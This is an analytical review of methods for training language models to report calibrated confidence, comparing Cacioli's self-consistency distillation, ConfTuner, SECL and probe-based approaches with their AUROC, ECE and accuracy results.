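Repeated sampling requires extra computation for every question a user asks. Cacioli tried to limit the sampling to a single round before training, then trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on ten samples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the preregistered experiment failed and that a later exploratory one succeeded.

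Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and set a target confidence for each question, ranging from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence. The preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers.

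That filter removed almost every example of doubt. Of the 1,107 questions left, 963 had a target of 95%, and a model can fit such data well by writing 95% every time. Confidence became even less informative, and the rules Cacioli had set in advance called for stopping. Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions and trained again. On 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, the results were:

| | Before training | Filtered targets (preregistered) | All targets (exploratory) |
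|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Ceiling rate | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

A control model trained on randomly shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain came from matching targets to questions, not from practice with the format. But the model trained on matched targets used essentially two confidence values. It assigned 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% to 498, of which 77.1% were right, giving an ECE of about 0.18. Relabelling the two values as 22% and 77% would remove nearly all of that error.

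Accuracy fell by 7.5 points in the exploratory run and by 7.6 in the preregistered run, whose restored data contained only right answers. False answers in the restored data are therefore probably not the main cause of the loss.

Probes trained on the same 2,000 questions did better without changing the model. Across the six combinations of layer and token that Cacioli tried, AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837. The best probe read a middle layer at the last token of the answer. The uncertainty in the first token's probabilities reached 0.701 without any training. The retrained model's advantage is that its confidence appears in ordinary text, so anyone who can read the activations would have little reason to prefer it.

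The MMLU results warrant more caution. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, and accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on two thousand trivia questions is unlikely to add that much knowledge. Training also changed the reply format, and Cacioli used a different parser for each version of the model, so part of the accuracy gain may come from differences in scoring.

### The answer key behind the 0.999

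The paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample agreement and concludes that training preserved about 77.5% of the available discrimination. But the agreement score counts how many samples are *correct*, which requires an answer key that deployed systems don't have. It uses the model's success rate on a question to predict whether the model will succeed on the same question again, so a near-perfect result is almost guaranteed.

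The training targets use the same count. The paper says they come from the model's own samples and not from an outside source of correctness, but computing them also requires an answer key. Gemma got 729 of the 2,000 training questions wrong in all ten samples. Scoring against the key gives each of these a target of 5%, whereas a target based on agreement among the samples would be high wherever the model repeated the same mistake.

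Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured true agreement between repeated samples from Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA, which gave an AUROC of 0.713. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and prompts, but it suggests that the trained model, at 0.774, did no worse than real sampling, and that it learned which answers were likely to be wrong more from the marks than from the sampling.

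Li, He and colleagues compared confidence targets that took account of whether sampled answers were correct with targets that did not, averaging results over TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA. For Mistral-7B, AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.702 when the target was the share of correct samples, but only to 0.656 when it was how scattered the samples were. For Llama-3-8B, the two targets did about equally well (0.614 and 0.620, up from 0.594). Their method, CogAlign, combines correctness with scatter and scored highest on both models, at 0.727 and 0.642. Its target is meant to reflect what the model believes rather than its chance of being right, so even a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way receives a target of 25%, higher than if the wrong answers were scattered.

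### A training loss that rewards honest reports

*ConfTuner* needs the answer key too, but only one answer per question. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let the model answer, mark the answer as right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$), and read the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each confidence value $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$. The loss is the Brier score the model should expect from its own report:

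$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance $\eta$ of being right, the average loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N} - \eta\right)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)\right].$$

As with the ordinary Brier score, only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when all the probability is on the value nearest to $\eta$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 95% gives an average score of 0.3625, compared with 0.24 for reporting 60%, where lower is better.

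This reward for honesty does not give a model knowledge it lacks. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence.

In practice, discrimination improved as well. The models trained on 2,000 marked answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. These are averages over HotpotQA and four unseen question sets:

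| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Both scores improved in all twelve combinations of model and unseen question set, though a few gains were tiny. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 5.4. The results also depended on the choice of training questions. After training on school maths problems, Llama's average AUROC was 0.641 instead of 0.674.

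The proof describes the lowest possible loss, which a short training run may not reach. After training on HotpotQA, Qwen's ECE on that dataset was still 0.421, compared with 0.041 for Llama.

Li, Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, or probe, on Llama's final layer. Its average AUROC was 0.656, slightly below the 0.674 from training the model itself. Cacioli instead found that probes beat the retrained model, but the best of those probes used a middle layer.

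### Training during use

SECL, the method that Hedna and colleagues propose, trains a model on the questions it meets in use, without marking the answers. It relies on P(True) being better calibrated than stated confidence. The untrained model rates its answer and four alternatives, and a formula turns these ratings into a relative confidence $c^*$. For multiple-choice questions, the alternatives are the other options. If $c$ is the stated confidence, the training target is

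$$\hat{c} = c + 0.5 \times \text{clip}(c^* - c,\ -0.15,\ 0.15),$$

where "clip" limits the difference to 0.15 in either direction. A model that states 90% when $c^*$ is 30% therefore gets a target of 82.5%. Small steps limit the damage when $c^*$ is wrong. To save computation, SECL trains in bursts of 50 questions, which start when a change in the model's token probabilities suggests that the subject has changed.

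Hedna and colleagues ran it on 2,000 questions in a fixed order: school maths, MMLU, ARC-Challenge, then TruthfulQA.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, reversed order | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of $c^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |
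| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78%, or by 16% to 60% with the subjects in reverse order. Accuracy in the main run changed by less than one point. But discrimination worsened in three of the four models, and in all four it ended up well below that of the training signal. Gemma's Brier score was 0.254 and Phi's was 0.251. Using each model's overall accuracy as its confidence on every question would have given better scores, 0.250 for Gemma and 0.222 for Phi. SECL takes less compute than calculating $c^*$ for every question (1.8 to 4.6 forward passes on average, against six), but using $c^*$ directly would work better for deciding which answers to accept.

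The method also needs some marked answers, although it is described as "label-free". The formula for $c^*$ contains a temperature that Hedna and colleagues chose separately for each model from exploratory runs. The chosen values are those with the lowest ECE, which can't be calculated without marked answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, $c^*$ had an ECE of 0.120 at the chosen temperature of 3.0. At 0.7, the temperature chosen for Llama 3.2 3B, the ECE was 0.234, which is worse than that of the 8B model's original stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-3B, no temperature they tried made $c^*$ better calibrated than stated confidence, so $c^*$ gave SECL nothing useful to train the model on. A developer needs some marked answers to find out whether $c^*$ is better calibrated than stated confidence for a given model.

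Hedna and colleagues also tried ten-sample agreement as the training target for Llama 3.2 3B. ECE rose to 0.432, and AUROC fell to 0.443. They conclude that the model inherited the overconfidence of its target, but the agreement scores themselves had an ECE of only 0.093. Overconfidence alone also can't explain an ECE of 0.432. SECL's highest confidence value is 95%, and reporting it for every answer at 56.4% accuracy would give an ECE of 0.386, so some answers must have become underconfident. The result is stronger evidence against this combination of target and training procedure than against agreement in general.

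### What models learn from their own marks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what trained confidence tracks. They trained ten open-weight models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy here means the probability a model assigns to the correct option. The training added a small set of weights and a probe to each model, and the test questions came from topics left out of training.

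Before training, the percentages that the models wrote had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. The trained probes reached 0.73. To see where the improvement came from, Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with a second quantity, output consistency:

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. It is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability, so it plays the same role as answer agreement. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it prefers. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

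On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, which closely resembles the other sums in the training data, while the medical test used separate specialties such as ophthalmology.

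The same pattern appeared across models. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data. The models learned to match their confidence to consistency early in training, and learned how accurate they were on particular training questions only later. What they learned later carried over only to similar questions.

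### Errors that a model makes every time

The finding means that training a model on answers marked right or wrong can lower its inflated confidence in new subjects without exposing the errors it makes consistently. For example, a model might answer 100 unfamiliar questions, give the same answer to each one every time it is repeated, and get 80 right. If nothing else distinguishes the questions, the best prediction is an 80% chance of being right on each. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated, and a proper scoring rule would reward them, but no confidence threshold can separate the 20 wrong answers from the 80 right ones.

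SECL's results on TruthfulQA suggest that some such errors can be detected, although Yax and colleagues suggest that they may be undetectable from the model alone, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. For the three smallest models, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.301 to 0.592 on these misconceptions, but $c^*$ scored 0.729 to 0.818. Comparing an answer with its rivals evidently revealed some confident mistakes. However, the rivals were the listed options, which always include the right answer. With free-text questions, the model would have to think of the right answer itself. The experiment also did not check whether the models would repeat these mistakes in every sample. After SECL's training, AUROC on TruthfulQA was between 0.343 and 0.454, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

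Training the model on graded answers from the subject it will be used for is a more dependable remedy, because confidence tracks accuracy on questions similar to the training data. If a developer can't collect graded answers, detecting an error that the model makes consistently requires outside information, such as a reference text, a different model or a person.

### The methods compared

The AUROC figures below come from different models and questions, so they show the effect of each method better than they rank the methods.

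| Method | Marked answers needed | Computing cost | Effect on discrimination | Effect on accuracy | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | None | Ten extra answers per question | AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81 on TriviaQA | None | Needs no training, but misses repeated mistakes |
| DiNCo | None | 32% more than ten samples | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88 on TriviaQA | None if the ordinary answer is kept; otherwise 11 to 19 points lower in one study | Needs no training; no clear gain over agreement on biographies |
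| Cacioli's training on sample counts | 2,000 questions, ten answers each | Training, then one answer | 0.554 to 0.774 | 7.5 points lower on TriviaQA | 0.535 to 0.616 on MMLU |
| ConfTuner | 2,000 answers | Four minutes of training on four graphics cards, then one answer | Average AUROC up by 0.07 to 0.16 | From 5.7 points lower to 5.4 higher | AUROC rose on all four unseen question sets |
| SECL | None in training, but some to set the temperature | 1.8 to 4.6 forward passes per question | Better in one model, worse in three | Within one point in the main run | Adapts during use, but depends on the order of subjects |
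| Probe and added weights (Yax and colleagues) | About 10,000 to 109,000 questions | Training, then a separate pass for confidence | Correlation with accuracy of 0.73, against 0.04 for written percentages | None if the original model answers; the retrained one can't | Follows consistency more than accuracy |

Only Hedna and colleagues ran two of the newer methods, DiNCo and SECL, on the same models and question sets. DiNCo had the higher AUROC on all four models, while SECL had a lower ECE on three and the same ECE on Phi 3.5 Mini.
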